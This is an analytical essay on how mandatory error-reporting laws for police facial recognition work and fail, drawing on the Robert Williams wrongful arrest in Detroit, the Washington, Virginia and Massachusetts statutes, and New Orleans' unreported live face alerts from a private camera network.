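# Mandatory incident and error disclosure as a feedback channel for deployed AI

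## What error disclosure laws require and how a report is meant to change conduct

Error disclosure laws require organisations that build or use AI systems to report when those systems go wrong. The duty may fall on the developer, which builds the system, or on the deployer, which uses it, such as a police force or a hospital. Required reports range from a yearly count of face recognition searches to a notice that a car has crashed while driving itself. The laws all have much the same purpose. An organisation that has to report its errors should start to notice them, and a regulator, a court or the public should then be able to make it act on them.

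A false match in police facial recognition is a clear example of an AI error. The software links a face to the wrong person, and that person may go to jail.

### The arrest of Robert Williams

On 2 October 2018 a man in a baseball cap stole five watches from a Shinola store in Detroit. Five months later the city's police sent stills from the shop's security video to the Michigan State Police, where an analyst searched for the face among about 49 million arrest photos, prison photos, and current and old driving licence photos. King (2023), a biometrics researcher later hired by lawyers for Robert Williams, who lived in a Detroit suburb, reconstructed the search in *Expert Witness Report by Dr. Michael C King*. Two matching programs each returned 243 candidates. An expired licence photo of Williams ranked ninth on one list. He did not appear on the other, and his current licence photo, also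 in the database, appeared on neither. The analyst also tried an FBI system, which returned no candidates. She rated the picture "poor" but still chose Williams as a lead, and a supervisor approved the choice four minutes after receiving it. The document sent back to Detroit carried a warning in capitals that it was not a positive identification.

A detective then showed a line-up of six photos, including Williams's, to a security contractor who had only watched the video. She picked Williams. Officers arrested him outside his home on 9 January 2020, in front of his wife and two small daughters, and held him for about 30 hours. Prosecutors dropped the charge two weeks later.

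The detective had the clearest duty to disclose, because he owed the prosecutor and the magistrate an honest account of his evidence when he asked for a warrant. According to the American Civil Liberties Union's *First Amended Complaint* (2023), which sets out Williams's case against the city, the detective wrote that facial recognition "came back with a hit" and left out the poor image, the expired licence and the fact that the contractor had witnessed nothing. A complaint is one side's account, but PBS's *Detroit police challenged over face recognition flaws* quotes the same wording from police records.

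Nobody seems to have had a comparable duty towards Williams. He learned that a computer had picked him out only when officers interviewing him turned over a sheet with the two photographs on it. The department also did not have to tell anyone outside it that a face search had led to the arrest of the wrong man. The Detroit Police Department's *Facial Recognition* (2019), the directive in force by the time of the arrest, required a weekly report to the Board of Police Commissioners, the civilian body that oversees the force. That report had to give the number of searches, the crimes under investigation, the number of leads and any confirmed breach of policy. A yearly report had to evaluate how well the technology worked and mention relevant lawsuits or settlements. The yearly report could include a wrongful arrest, but it was certain to do so only if the person arrested sued.

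The error became public through lawyers. Williams's attorney asked the police for their records in February 2020 and, according to FOX 2 Detroit's *Father arrested after license "matches" surveillance in Detroit facial recognition software*, still had not received them when the ACLU publicly raised the matter with the department. The ACLU's case page, *Williams v. City of Detroit*, describes Williams's arrest as the first publicly reported wrongful arrest from a false match. In July the police chief told the board that it was "clearly sloppy, sloppy investigative work".

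Williams's case was the first to be publicly reported, but the same detective had earlier used a face search, followed by a photo line-up, to get a warrant for a man named Michael Oliver. Officers arrested Oliver on 31 July 2019 and held him for three days. About two weeks later, according to the ACLU, a prosecutor saw that he was not the man in the picture and dropped the charges. Nearly five months after that, officers drove to Williams's house with a warrant that rested on the same sort of evidence. If someone had been required to report the Oliver error, and someone else to look for similar cases, Williams's case would not have been hard to find.

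### How a face search produces false matches

Face recognition software turns a photograph of a face into a template, a mathematical description of its features, and compares it with other templates, giving each comparison a similarity score. In one-to-one matching, the software compares a face with a single stored picture, as a phone does when its owner unlocks it. Police looking for an unknown suspect use one-to-many matching, which compares the face with every picture in a database. The operator may set a similarity threshold, a score below which the system shows no candidate. A higher threshold produces fewer false matches, but the system more often misses the right person when they are in the database. King points out that no universal score counts as a match, since each vendor calculates scores differently.

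The false match rate is the share of comparisons between two different people that score above the threshold anyway. The figures in use are tiny. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that tests this software, uses a default rate of 0.000001, or one in a million, in its one-to-one tests, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*. For unlocking a phone that is superb. But suppose that police search a database of 49 million photographs at the same setting, and that each comparison with a stranger has the same small chance of going wrong. The expected number of false matches from one search is

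49,000,000 × 0.000001 = 49.

The search returns about 49 wrong faces and, at best, the right one. To average one false match per hundred searches, the false match rate would have to be about one in five billion.

This calculation is rough, and it probably makes the Detroit search look more reliable than it was. King cites NIST's finding that false positive rates often differ between demographic groups by factors of 10 to more than 100, so an average can be badly wrong for a particular suspect. Accuracy also depends on picture quality. The mugshots in one NIST test averaged 113 pixels between the eyes, while King put the Detroit still at 17 to 20. He knew of no large evaluation on pictures that poor.

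The Michigan system also appears to have run without an effective threshold. State police staff testified that each program returned either 243 candidates or none. If every candidate is a different person, at most one of the 243 can be right, so at least 99.6 per cent of the list is wrong. If the thief has no photo in the database, the whole list is wrong. The Detroit Police Department's *Facial Recognition* (2024), a presentation to the police board, states that any result "will always be false" in that case. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021) classes a search with the threshold at zero as "investigation", separate from "identification".

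Face recognition systems normally return wrong faces on a candidate list, and a duty to report every one would produce too many reports to read. The law has to set a later point at which a false match must be reported, such as when an analyst passes on a name or when officers make an arrest. This legal reporting threshold is separate from the similarity threshold in the software.

### What deployers disclose, and to whom

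The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 642 (Ting)* (2023) describes a bill before the California legislature that combined most of the available kinds of disclosure. One was the expected error rate, which is disclosed before any harm occurs. Under the bill, police could use only software that had scored 98 per cent true positives in NIST's tests. Advance figures like this are easy to supply because a laboratory produces them once for every buyer. But a true positive rate measures only how often the software finds the right person when that person is in the database. It doesn't measure how readily the software offers someone else, which was the problem in Williams's case, so a product could pass the California test while constantly making that error.

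Periodic counts are published afterwards and cover all use over a week or a year. Detroit still publishes them, and the Detroit Police Department's *Weekly Report on Facial Recognition* (2025) for the week ending 21 December lists nine searches in the year to date, one lead and no searches that violated policy. It charts the type of crime, the race and gender of the person pictured and the source of the picture, but does not record whether the lead was right. In this format, the search that misidentified Williams would have counted as one search and one lead, the same as a correct identification. An analyst can also follow every rule and still name the wrong person, so a count of zero violations does not rule out a misidentification.

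Only counts of searches can supply the denominator for an error rate. King knew of five documented wrongful arrests in May 2023, and Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* puts the US total at at least nine as of March 2026. Neither figure comes with a number of searches, and both cover only the arrests that came to light.

An incident report describes what happened in a single event, when it happened and, if possible, why. Detroit's 2019 directive required this type of report only for deliberate misuse. The department had to notify the board, the mayor and city council leaders within 24 hours if anyone ran a face search on people solely because of, for example, their politics, religion or race. An honest mistake that put a man in jail did not have to be reported. The California bill came closer to requiring disclosure of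 such mistakes. Police would have had to give the person arrested the picture they searched with, any changes they had made to it and the full candidate list in rank order, which would have shown Williams that he was ninth.

Who receives the information matters just as much. Under the California bill, police forces would report to the State Auditor, who would publish a yearly account. A force that the auditor found in violation would have to stop using the technology until it had corrected the violation. A regulator with such powers can compare forces and act on what it finds, though it can also hold a report for years without acting on it. Publication reaches people a regulator would not think to tell, such as a defence lawyer with a similar case or another force that uses the same software. But a deployer that knows its report will be read by the public, and by anyone who might sue, has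 a strong reason to write as little as possible.

Disclosure also reaches defendants and prosecutors, who are perhaps the most important audience in police work because they can act before a conviction. New Jersey requires that defendants be told when facial recognition is used in their case, according to Royal Examiner's *Facial Recognition in Policing is Getting State-by-State Guardrails*, which counts 15 states with some law on the subject at the start of 2025. Detroit police must give prosecutors the details of a search under the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024), which settled Williams's lawsuit and also required an audit of past arrests.

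An agency's internal checks are a weak substitute for disclosing errors to outsiders. The Perpetual Line-Up (2016), a survey of police face recognition by a Georgetown University law centre, found only one agency that could document a working audit system. That agency, the Michigan State Police, supplied Williams's name three years later.

### From an error to a change in conduct

For disclosure to prevent the next error, a chain of events has to hold from end to end:

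1. An error occurs.
2. Someone notices it.
3. Someone recognises it as an event that has to be reported.
4. The developer or deployer reports it.
5. A person with the power to act reads the report.
6. Something changes as a result, and somebody checks that the change works.

In Williams's case, the error occurred in March 2019 and went unnoticed for ten months, until he held the picture up beside his own face in the interview room. No rule required anyone to report the false match, so it was left to lawyers and journalists to publicize the error and press for changes.

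The sixth step is easy to underrate. The September 2019 directive limited face searches to violent crime and home invasion, and it required a second examiner and a supervisor to confirm every lead. The policy had been in force for nearly four months when officers arrested Williams, though police leaders told the board that the arrest would not have happened under it. The department had left the old warrants as they were, and the policy, as the ACLU complained, made no provision for reviewing leads from earlier searches.

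The theory behind such laws comes largely from three American policy scholars, Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil. *Targeting Transparency* (Weil, Graham and Fung, 2013) uses the term "targeted transparency" for policies under which a government compels companies or agencies to disclose information in a standard format to reduce a specific risk. Freedom of information laws are broader and treat open records as a good in themselves. When targeted transparency policies work, they do so through what the scholars call an action cycle. Users see the information, understand it and use it in their decisions. The disclosing organisation then notices that users are behaving differently and changes what it does. For example, when restaurants display hygiene grades in their windows, diners avoid the places with bad grades, and the owners clean their kitchens. The Transparency Policy Project, the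 scholars' research group, attributes the owners' response to self-interest.

Weil, Fung and colleagues (2006), in *The effectiveness of regulatory disclosure policies*, compared eight disclosure systems and concluded that the most important condition for success is that both users and disclosers make the information part of their decisions. Many systems do not meet this condition. Fung, Graham and Weil (2007), in *Full Disclosure*, analysed eighteen policies and found that the information was often incomplete, incomprehensible or irrelevant to its intended users.

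The theory does not fit AI errors perfectly. Williams could not choose another police force. When the people at risk have no choice, others must use the information for them, and in Detroit that meant the police board, prosecutors and judges. Weil and colleagues allow for third parties who act through politics instead of the market, but warn that their aims may differ from those of the people they claim to represent. A second difference seems to me minor in their account but important here. The action cycle starts with information that the discloser can collect, but nobody can collect information about a false match until someone notices it, which is why three of the six steps come before any report.

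There is some evidence that a duty to disclose can change conduct even before anyone responds to the disclosures. Weil and colleagues note that some chemical companies required to publish their toxic emissions began cutting them before the press or the public had responded. They also describe how hospitals that must publish some measures of patient safety may let unpublished risks grow or discourage the sickest patients from coming. Similarly, a police force required to report its false matches could lower the number by not looking for them.

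Disclosure is sometimes the wrong tool. Weil and colleagues say this is the case when a risk has no agreed measure or the responsible agency lacks the capacity to oversee the system. They suggest that a ban may be better where disclosure would leave an unacceptable hazard in place. Williams and more than 30 civil rights and social justice organisations opposed the California bill despite its disclosure requirements. In a letter quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Williams wrote that since his arrest police had misidentified and detained at least four other people, all Black men like him.

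## Washington, Virginia and Massachusetts: state laws on reporting facial recognition use

Three states have passed reporting laws of the kind that California was considering. Washington passed its law in 2020, Massachusetts at the end of the same year and Virginia in 2022, and the laws differ in what agencies must report. Before using a system, a Washington agency must explain how accurate the software is and what the agency will do about errors. Massachusetts police send the state a record of every search. Virginia police had to publish yearly totals until the law expired in July 2026. None of the three laws requires anyone to report a false match.

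### Washington: a report written before the first search

A 2020 Washington State law requires a state or local agency that wants to use a facial recognition service to first file a notice of intent with a "legislative authority", normally the council for a city. The agency must then write an accountability report that identifies the product and vendor, states the purpose and explains how the agency will handle data, train staff and test the system. It must take public comments and hold at least three community meetings, and it must publicise the final report at least 90 days before using the system. It must update the report every two years.

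The report must give the software's rate of false matches and explain how the agency will address error rates, "determined independently", above one per cent. The provision does not specify which error rate it means. A system that misses the right person in one per cent of searches performs well, but one with a false match rate of one per cent per comparison would be useless for police work, because a search of a million photographs would produce about 10,000 wrong faces. Even a far lower rate leaves wrong faces in a search of a large database, as the Detroit arithmetic showed, so an agency could truthfully report a rate well below one per cent and not have to plan how to reduce it.

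The report must also describe the channels for feedback from people affected by the system and the wider community, and how the agency will respond. The agency doesn't have to publish the feedback it receives. People also need to know about a search before they can give feedback on it. A companion section, Washington State Legislature's *Disclosure to criminal defendants* (2020), requires an agency that used facial recognition on a criminal defendant to tell that person "in a timely manner prior to trial". Williams had no such right. Prosecutors dropped his charge after two weeks, and even in Washington, a person whose case ended that early might never hear about the search because there would be no trial.

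The most promising provision requires an agency that wants to buy a system to make vendors disclose any complaints or reports of bias about it. A vendor may supply many police forces and notice patterns that a single force would miss, so a Washington city could in principle learn from a mistake made in Michigan. However, the disclosure goes only to the buying agency, which does not have to publish it, pass it to the legislative authority or include it in the accountability report. Anyone else would probably have to file a public records request to see it. The duty also applies at the time of purchase, so vendors may not disclose complaints they receive later. And vendors can disclose only what they know, which is not much if their customers don't record false matches.

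An earlier version of the bill, heard in the Senate in January 2020, would also have required agencies to write an annual report listing violations of their own safeguards and any complaints received, and then hold community meetings to discuss it, according to the Association of Washington Cities' *Bill establishing facial recognition regulations receives a hearing* (2020). The association, which represents city governments, objected to the number of reports and lobbied for a single annual one. The annual report appears in neither the enacted section on accountability reports nor the one on records, though it is unclear whether the lobbying had anything to do with this. Although the cities had asked for an annual report, the legislature kept the one due every two years, which mostly describes what an agency intends to do.

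Neither section sets a penalty for an agency that files a poor report or none. Systems already under contract on 1 July 2021 are exempt until the agency renews or extends the contract, so the agencies that have used the technology longest could be the last to report on it.

The number of agencies that have filed is hard to establish. Local agencies file with their own councils, so a full count would mean asking each council. State agencies file with the Technology Services Board, which must post what it receives. In April 2026, the *Facial Recognition* page of WaTech, the state's technology agency, had a heading for notices of intent but no visible entries beneath it. State agencies may not have filed any notices, or the page may have been incomplete.

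### Virginia: twelve items and no reports

A 2021 Virginia act barred local and campus police from buying or deploying facial recognition unless a statute expressly allowed it, according to a summary by VPAP (2021), a non-profit that tracks the state's politics. A year later the legislature passed SB 741, which allowed police to use the technology for fourteen purposes, such as identifying a suspect, a missing person or a body. As in the California bill, the software had to score at least 98 per cent true positives in a NIST test. Police could not cite a match in an affidavit to establish probable cause for a warrant. This rule would have kept the "hit" out of the Detroit detective's request.

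In return, police forces that used the technology had to collect data on it and publish a report by 1 April each year. The Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services' *Use of Facial Recognition Technology by Virginia Law Enforcement Agencies* (2025) lists twelve items:

1. a complete history of each user's queries
2. the total number of queries
3. the number of queries that produced a list of possible candidates
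4. the number of times an examiner offered investigators a lead
5. the number of cases closed because of such a lead
6. the types of crime under investigation
7. the kind of image database searched
8. the demographics of the people whose images police searched
9. any other bodies that received the data
10. any unauthorised access to the system
11. the vendor and the algorithm
12. any outside tests of the algorithm, including differences between demographic groups

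There is no count of false matches or complaints. A search that sent police after the wrong man would be counted only as a query and a lead, as in Detroit's weekly reports. Police in London publish the number of false alerts from their live cameras, so counting errors is possible for at least some uses.

The number of cases closed is the closest thing to a measure of accuracy, but Virginia officials reasoned that nobody could separate the effect of a face search from that of the other evidence that closed a case. To improve the measure, the Virginia State Police and Department of Criminal Justice Services' *Facial Recognition Technology Guide for Agency Reporting Requirements* (2023) instead asks departments whether, for each query, the investigation had confirmed by the time the case closed that the person offered as a lead was involved. Departments can answer yes, no or still under investigation.

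With those answers, the state could have subtracted the confirmed leads and those in open cases from the total, leaving the people whom an examiner had put forward but an investigation had not confirmed. Some would have been false matches, and others the right people with too little evidence against them. The method would have missed anyone who was misidentified and wrongly convicted, because that lead would have been recorded as confirmed. It would still have given a reviewer a short list of cases to reopen.

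SB 741 required the department to analyse the data by November 2025 and to make recommendations on, among other things, the accuracy of identification across demographic groups. When staff checked in May 2025, no police department had reported any use for 2023 or 2024, and staff found nothing on departments' websites or social media pages either. The State Police had published its annual reports, which all showed no searches, although it had a facial recognition system until March 2024. With no data to analyse, the department made no recommendations.

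It then tried to find out why nobody had reported. In May and June 2025 it surveyed 199 local and campus police departments, asking about searches made through other agencies, regional networks and commercial vendors as well as their own. It received 164 replies and discarded ten as duplicates or obviously wrong. Of the remaining 154 departments, 151 said they had not used facial recognition in those two years and three said they had. Two of the three had not reported because the searches involved open investigations, and the third did not know it had to report.

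The department noted that the law allows police to withhold data about open investigations, but the exemption looks narrower than that. It lets police exclude such data "from public disclosure", which doesn't obviously excuse them from sending it to the department, and the state's model policy provided for an agreement to keep the data secure and not release it. In a small town, the type of crime and the suspect's race might alert someone to an investigation, but it is hard to see how the number of searches alone would.

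None of the three departments known to have used the technology had reported it. The capture rate, which is the share of events found by an independent check that had also been reported, was therefore zero. However, three is a tiny sample, and the check was barely independent because the survey relied on the word of the same departments whose reporting was being checked.

The department explained the empty returns by saying that the vast majority of departments did not use facial recognition, which is probably true. Of the 151 non-users, 132 had never considered or looked into it. When asked why, they most often cited a lack of money (67 departments), while 57 gave no particular reason and had never thought of it. Only eight mentioned the difficulty of complying with the state's policy or reporting rules, so the reporting duty does not seem to have deterred many.

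But the survey is weak evidence that only three departments used it. Forty-five of the 199 gave no usable answer, and the department did not survey sheriffs' offices, which do much of the policing in Virginia's counties. For its *Summary Report on Surveillance Technology Equipment Procured by Virginia Law Enforcement Agencies* (2024), the department had already asked every agency in the state, including sheriffs, what surveillance equipment it had procured. Officials had given facial recognition its own line on the form to help with the SB 741 data, and seven of the 275 agencies that replied said they had procured it. This does not prove that anyone broke the law, since an agency may not use a system it procures and the State Police may have been one of the seven, but those seven would have been the obvious agencies to ask first.

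Facial recognition was in use nearby. The Montgomery County Police Department, across the Potomac in Maryland, reported 71 searches and 26 leads for 2025 under state law. Virginia police have failed to report on another surveillance technology, automated licence plate readers. WHRO's *Virginia legislators ding local law enforcement over surveillance abuses* (2026) describes a State Crime Commission report which found that some localities were not reporting how they used the readers. The commission did not name them. Senator Scott Surovell, who sponsored SB 741, was among the critics.

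Virginia's reporting rule made missing reports hard to detect. Only departments that used facial recognition had to report, so a department that had never used it and one that ignored the law both filed nothing. The guide did provide for a "zero report" when there had been no queries. If every department had been required to file at least a zero report, a missing report would itself have been a breach that the state could pursue. Departments also had little to fear from being caught, because the Code of Virginia's *Facial recognition technology; authorized uses* made it a misdemeanour for an operator to run an unauthorised search but set no penalty for failing to publish the report.

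SB 741 expired on 1 July 2026. According to the Virginia Commonwealth's Attorneys' Services Council's *2026 Legislative Update* (2026), the whole act lapsed, including the reporting duty, the permission to use the technology, the minimum accuracy requirement, the rule about warrants and the criminal penalties. The Code of Virginia's *Facial recognition technology; approval; penalty* shows that the 2021 text is back in force for campus police, who may not buy or deploy the technology unless a statute expressly authorises it. The 2021 act put local police under the same rule.

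The expiry of the State Police section of the code seems to leave that force with neither a ban on facial recognition nor a duty to report its use, because the section dates from 2022 and the 2021 act covered only local and campus forces. This may not matter at present, since the Virginia State Police's *Facial Recognition Technology Annual Report* (2025) again recorded no queries, and the force had not replaced the system it gave up in 2024. But if any force in Virginia ran searches in the first half of 2026, its report would have been due in April 2027, nine months after the duty ended.

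Every agency still has a more modest duty to send the state a yearly list of its surveillance technology. Under the Code of Virginia's *Surveillance technology reporting by state and local law-enforcement agencies and sheriff's departments*, the list must now include systems that an agency uses or accesses through someone else, as well as those it has procured. A legislator could learn from the list which departments have access to facial recognition, but not how often they search or what results from the searches.

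### Massachusetts: every search on record, but no outcomes

Of the three states, only Massachusetts has published a series of statistics. Under the Massachusetts General Court's *Section 220*, in force since July 2021, police who want to identify an unknown face must send a written request to the motor vehicle registry, the state police or the FBI. They normally need a court order, except in emergencies or to identify the dead. Each quarter, police give the Executive Office of Public Safety and Security documentation of every search, including who requested it and why, which database was searched and how many matches were returned. These quarterly files are not public records, but the office must publish the documentation and yearly totals by 1 September.

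Massachusetts's first report, the Executive Office of Public Safety and Security's *Facial Recognition Searches*, contained almost no numbers. The state police had used facial recognition in 2020 but had not distinguished attempts to identify unknown people from checks for fraudulent licences, so the office could not count the searches that the law covered. The force then changed its case management system to capture much of the required data. The reporting duty thus had a small effect on the police, who had to start recording information about their own work that they had previously lacked.

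The later figures come from the office's *Facial Recognition Annual Report* (2022) and its successors for 2023 and 2024.

| Period | Requests | Searches returning one potential match |
|---|---|---|
| September 2021 to September 2022 | 8 | 0 |
| September 2022 to October 2023 | 14 | 6 |
| September 2023 to September 2024 | 45 | 14 |

Two searches from September 2023 appear in both of the last two reports, so police made 65 separate requests in all, and 20 of them returned a potential match. The office gave no reason for the jump to 45. The reports show other signs of haste. The 2023 report came out in December, three months late. The text of the 2024 report divides the 45 requests into 37 with court orders and seven emergencies, which adds up to only 44, while the table below it shows eight without a court order.

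That table is still the most detailed public record that any of the three states has produced. Each row covers one search and gives the date and time, the officer's name, the suspected crime and, for the first time, a police case number. Of the 14 potential matches in 2023–24, three concerned dead people and eleven came from criminal investigations, including a rape and a homicide. No row shows whether the match was right, or whether police questioned or arrested anyone because of it. Biometric Update's *US state bill would put more restrictions on cops' use* reported the same gap in the previous year's report, which listed 20 potential matches.

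Every search in the Massachusetts tables shows either no match or exactly one. In the Williams case, by contrast, Michigan's two programs each returned 243 candidates. Most likely an examiner or a high similarity threshold had eliminated the other candidates in the Massachusetts searches before anyone filled in the form. If so, Massachusetts counts matches when a name reaches an investigator, which is a sensible point to count them.

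Two of the rows suggest what someone with access to the files might find. On 1 March 2024 a trooper in a Bristol County detective unit asked for help identifying a dead person, and the search returned a potential match. On 14 April a trooper in the same unit submitted another request to identify a dead person, under the same case number, and the search returned nothing. The first match may have been wrong, the second photograph may have been worse, or somebody may have mistyped the case number. The published table doesn't show which explanation is right, but a lawyer or journalist could use the case number to ask for the file.

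Adding the question in Virginia's guide about whether the investigation had confirmed the person's involvement would fill much of this gap. There were 20 potential matches in three years, so answering it would not take much work.

The totals may also miss some facial recognition use. The ACLU of Massachusetts' *Facial Recognition & COPLINK at the Northampton PD* describes records, obtained through a lawsuit, showing that the motor vehicle registry used to run searches for local, state and federal police and immigration agencies hundreds of times a year. The totals include only eight requests in the first full year under the new law. The need for a court order could explain most of the drop. If so, the law did change what police do, but by restricting searches rather than by requiring reports about them.

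Some of the activity may also have moved to where it isn't reported. The legal definition of a search excludes comparisons with video. Police are also allowed to receive evidence that somebody else produced with facial recognition, provided that no public agency knowingly solicited it or helped to obtain it in breach of the rules. All the searches in the published tables went through the state police, and the office describes no check on whether other agencies had filed everything they should.

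The legislature has done little with the figures. The Senate placed the 2024 report on file on 15 May 2025, the only action listed in the Massachusetts General Court's *Facial Recognition FY24 Annual Report* (2025). A bill to tighten the rules, the Massachusetts General Court's *House No. 4640*, would have a single state police group handle all the requests and record the data. BillTrack50 (2025), a service that tracks legislation, describes a bill that would also publish the race and gender of the people searched, and which reached the House Ways and Means Committee in October 2025. According to Biometric Update's *Massachusetts panel says use of facial recognition should be restricted*, a state commission had advised lawmakers to make police tell people charged with a crime that face biometrics had played a part in the investigation, and to give them a right to challenge the identification.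 This is more likely to expose errors than collecting data on searches, because defendants who have been misidentified already know it and have every reason to say so.

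## New Orleans and Detroit: what city police reported about face searches

Police in New Orleans and Detroit report their face searches under city rules rather than a state law. New Orleans police report to the city council, and their first figures included matches that turned out to be wrong, which the Massachusetts tables left out. But the reports omitted dozens of arrests involving live alerts from a private camera network. Detroit police have sent weekly counts to a civilian board for years, yet the city's known wrongful arrests came to light through the people arrested and their lawyers.

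### New Orleans: a quarterly report on a handful of searches

New Orleans police used facial recognition for years while denying it. The Lens' *City releases dozens of pages of emails on police use* reports that when the police admitted it in 2020, the city justified the earlier denials by saying it did not own the software. The police had access through the Louisiana State Police. The city council banned the technology that December, then reversed itself in July 2022 after a rise in violent crime and lobbying by the police, the mayor and a coalition of businesses and community groups. Two weeks later, the council passed a second ordinance to add "guardrails".

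Under the 2022 rules, a detective investigating a violent crime may send a still image to a state-run fusion centre in Baton Rouge, where police agencies share intelligence. Examiners there compare it with a database of photographs and return a match only if at least two agree. Each quarter the police department must tell the chair of the council's criminal justice committee how many searches it requested, how many produced a match, the suspects' demographics and whether an arrest followed, according to The Lens' *Council passes ‘guardrails’ ordinance on police use of facial recognition* and Governing's *New Orleans City Council Regulates Facial Recognition*.

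The sponsors had also wanted a judge to approve every search. The city's criminal court judges objected that they did not understand the technology well enough, and the sponsors dropped the requirement hours before the vote. That left the quarterly report as the main check from outside the department.

The first figures covered October 2022 to July 2023, and Verite News, a local newsroom, reported them from a summary by the council's data consultant. Police had made 15 requests, 14 to identify a Black man and one to identify a Black woman. They cancelled one after identifying the suspect by other means, and another was denied because the policy did not allow searches for identity fraud. The remaining 13 searches produced five possible identities. The summary classed two as "bad matches". In a third case, a homicide, officers arrested someone else and noted that the man the search had picked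 out was not in the area at the time. The other two cases were still open. Police had not arrested anyone a search had identified.

So at least two of the five names were wrong, and probably three. Five names are far too few to estimate an error rate, but Virginia and Massachusetts have published even less about whether leads were right. Officers found the errors before arresting the wrong person, so these were near misses. Neither account of the ordinance lists wrong matches among the details that must be reported, so officers probably added this information as remarks in their entries, which would mean that a useful error report took about one line per case.

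Two opponents of the technology took the low number of requests to mean that police rarely used it. The chief of staff to Helena Moreno, a council member who had sponsored the guardrails, wrote that people who had called facial recognition key to solving violent crime "were wrong". Another sponsor, Lesli Harris, told Verite News that it was clearly not one of the department's main tools. By then, however, private cameras had been scanning faces in the French Quarter for several months and sending the results to officers' phones.

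### The live alerts that the reports left out

The cameras belong to a network run by Project NOLA, a non-profit founded in 2009 by Bryan Lagarde, a former police officer. Businesses and residents host its roughly 5,000 cameras. In early 2023, after an $87,000 bequest, Lagarde began adding cameras that can recognise a face from about 700 feet away. Around 200 cameras now have this ability. They compare passers-by with a watchlist. When the software found a match, an app sent the person's name and location to any officer who had signed up.

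The public learned of the alerts that May from The Washington Post's *Police secretly monitored New Orleans with facial recognition cameras* (2025). On Facebook, Project NOLA had claimed a role in at least 34 arrests. The newspaper found none of these cases in the department's mandatory reports to the council. In most of the arrests for which police supplied detailed records, officers had not mentioned the face match in their police reports either. At least four of the people arrested faced only non-violent charges, although the council had limited face searches to violent crime.

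One case shows how an arrest could depend on facial recognition twice without appearing in the council's figures. A detective investigating the theft of a mobile phone sent Lagarde stills from the city's cameras. Lagarde searched for the suspect's clothing, found better footage of his face and used facial recognition to get a possible name. The detective found social media photographs of a man whose looks and tattoos matched, and obtained a warrant. Lagarde then put the man on the watchlist. A few days later, the cameras detected him in the French Quarter and alerted police, who arrested him. He pleaded guilty to theft. The police report credited Lagarde with helping to identify him but did not mention facial recognition. David Barnes, a police official who oversees legal research, said the detective had asked only for video.

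The official reports covered a small part of the activity. Between October 2022 and the newspaper's investigation, police told the council of one case in which a search through the fusion centre had helped lead to an arrest. Including Project NOLA's 34, someone credited facial recognition in 35 arrests, and the council had heard of about 3 per cent of them. The true share could be higher, because nobody could verify the 34 and Barnes said that Lagarde sometimes overstated the technology's role. It could also be lower, because Lagarde said he posted only a small fraction of his successful matches.

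The number of wrong alerts is unknown because the city did not track them and Project NOLA publishes no full account of its cases. Michigan Public's *Live cameras are tracking faces in New Orleans. Who should control them?* (2025) describes hundreds of hits on a busy day, from a watchlist of about 250 people. A person stopped because of a false alert might never learn why.

The department may have been unable to report the alerts. Matthew Wollenweber, a security engineer, asked for police records on several cases that Project NOLA had publicised. In an opinion piece for The Lens, *NOPD is using images of you from more than 5,000 cameras* (2025), he says he was told each time that there were none.

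Officers had reasons to avoid the official route through the fusion centre. A federally mandated audit in 2023 recorded investigators' complaints that the centre took too long and often found nothing. The reporting duty applied only to searches made through the centre, so officers who used the faster route also avoided the paperwork.

### Whether a tip counts as police use

Some city officials argued that police had nothing to report because they were only receiving tips. The department did not own the cameras, had no contract with Lagarde and could not search his system or edit his watchlist. The district attorney, Jason Williams, who had helped write the 2020 ban as a council member, told the Post that a call from Lagarde about a crime was "no different than Miss Johnson looking out of her window".

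This argument has some merit. Police cannot control what people tell them, and an officer who receives a name may not know that software produced it. Massachusetts makes a similar allowance for face matches that police did not knowingly solicit. The council member who sponsored the repeal of the New Orleans ban said that even under the ban, investigators could use information "if it was dropped into their lap".

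But police sought much of what Project NOLA supplied. Officers installed the app and signed up for the alerts, and the Post found police reports and internal emails in which they asked Lagarde to identify or locate suspects. Unlike a camera network, Miss Johnson can also testify in court about what she saw, and a defence lawyer can ask how good her eyesight is. The city's chief public defender, Danny Engelberg, pointed out that a private group has no duty to share information about its face matches, even when it could be critical evidence. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, called the arrangement a "shell game" that could get round the constitutional limits on police surveillance.

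The tip argument also resembles the city's excuse in 2020, when it denied using software because the city did not own it. The department has kept making the argument since the newspaper investigation. Stanley (2026) reports in *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law* that when Wollenweber filed complaints against officers who had sent photographs to Project NOLA, the department dismissed them because a request was not a "use" of facial recognition. That reading is strained, since the official process also consists of sending a photograph to somebody else, and the council's reports count those requests.

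A rule that tied reporting to what police did afterwards could have avoided the dispute. If officers had to report every stop, arrest or warrant that followed from a face match they knew about, it would not matter who owned the software or who made the first call.

### The pause and the attempt to change the law

The police superintendent, Anne Kirkpatrick, told Project NOLA on 8 April 2025 to turn off the automated alerts until she was sure they were legal. She said a captain had identified the problem during a review. The Post had been requesting public records about the alerts since February, but the published accounts do not show whether those requests prompted the review or the captain acted independently. The quarterly reports are very unlikely to have played a part, since they did not include the alerts.

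Kirkpatrick also promised a formal review of how many officers had used the alerts, how many arrests had resulted and how often the matches had been wrong. The ordinance had never required such an error report. Barnes hoped to finish the review before the council voted on new rules, but neither Michigan Public's account that December nor Stanley's the following April gives any findings.

Barnes drafted an ordinance that would have legalised the practice by letting police use "facial surveillance" to find and track people. *New Orleans May Hand Its Police Live Facial Recognition Tech* (French, 2025) reports that it covered 49 crimes, including purse snatching. Kirkpatrick wanted the city to run its own live system, and an escape from the local jail in May 2025 helped her case. Axios' *New Orleans may be first U.S. city to use live AI* cites Project NOLA's claim that its cameras found two of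 the ten escapees within ten minutes of receiving their details.

The draft would also have increased disclosure. The Washington Post's *New Orleans pushes to legalize police use of ‘facial surveillance’* (2025) explains that police would have had to report on the software and its accuracy, and that Project NOLA might have had to publish information about all its searches. Each quarterly report could then have included millions of scans, because a live system runs a search on every face that passes. Readers would learn very little from that total, and far more from the number of alerts and what officers did about each one.

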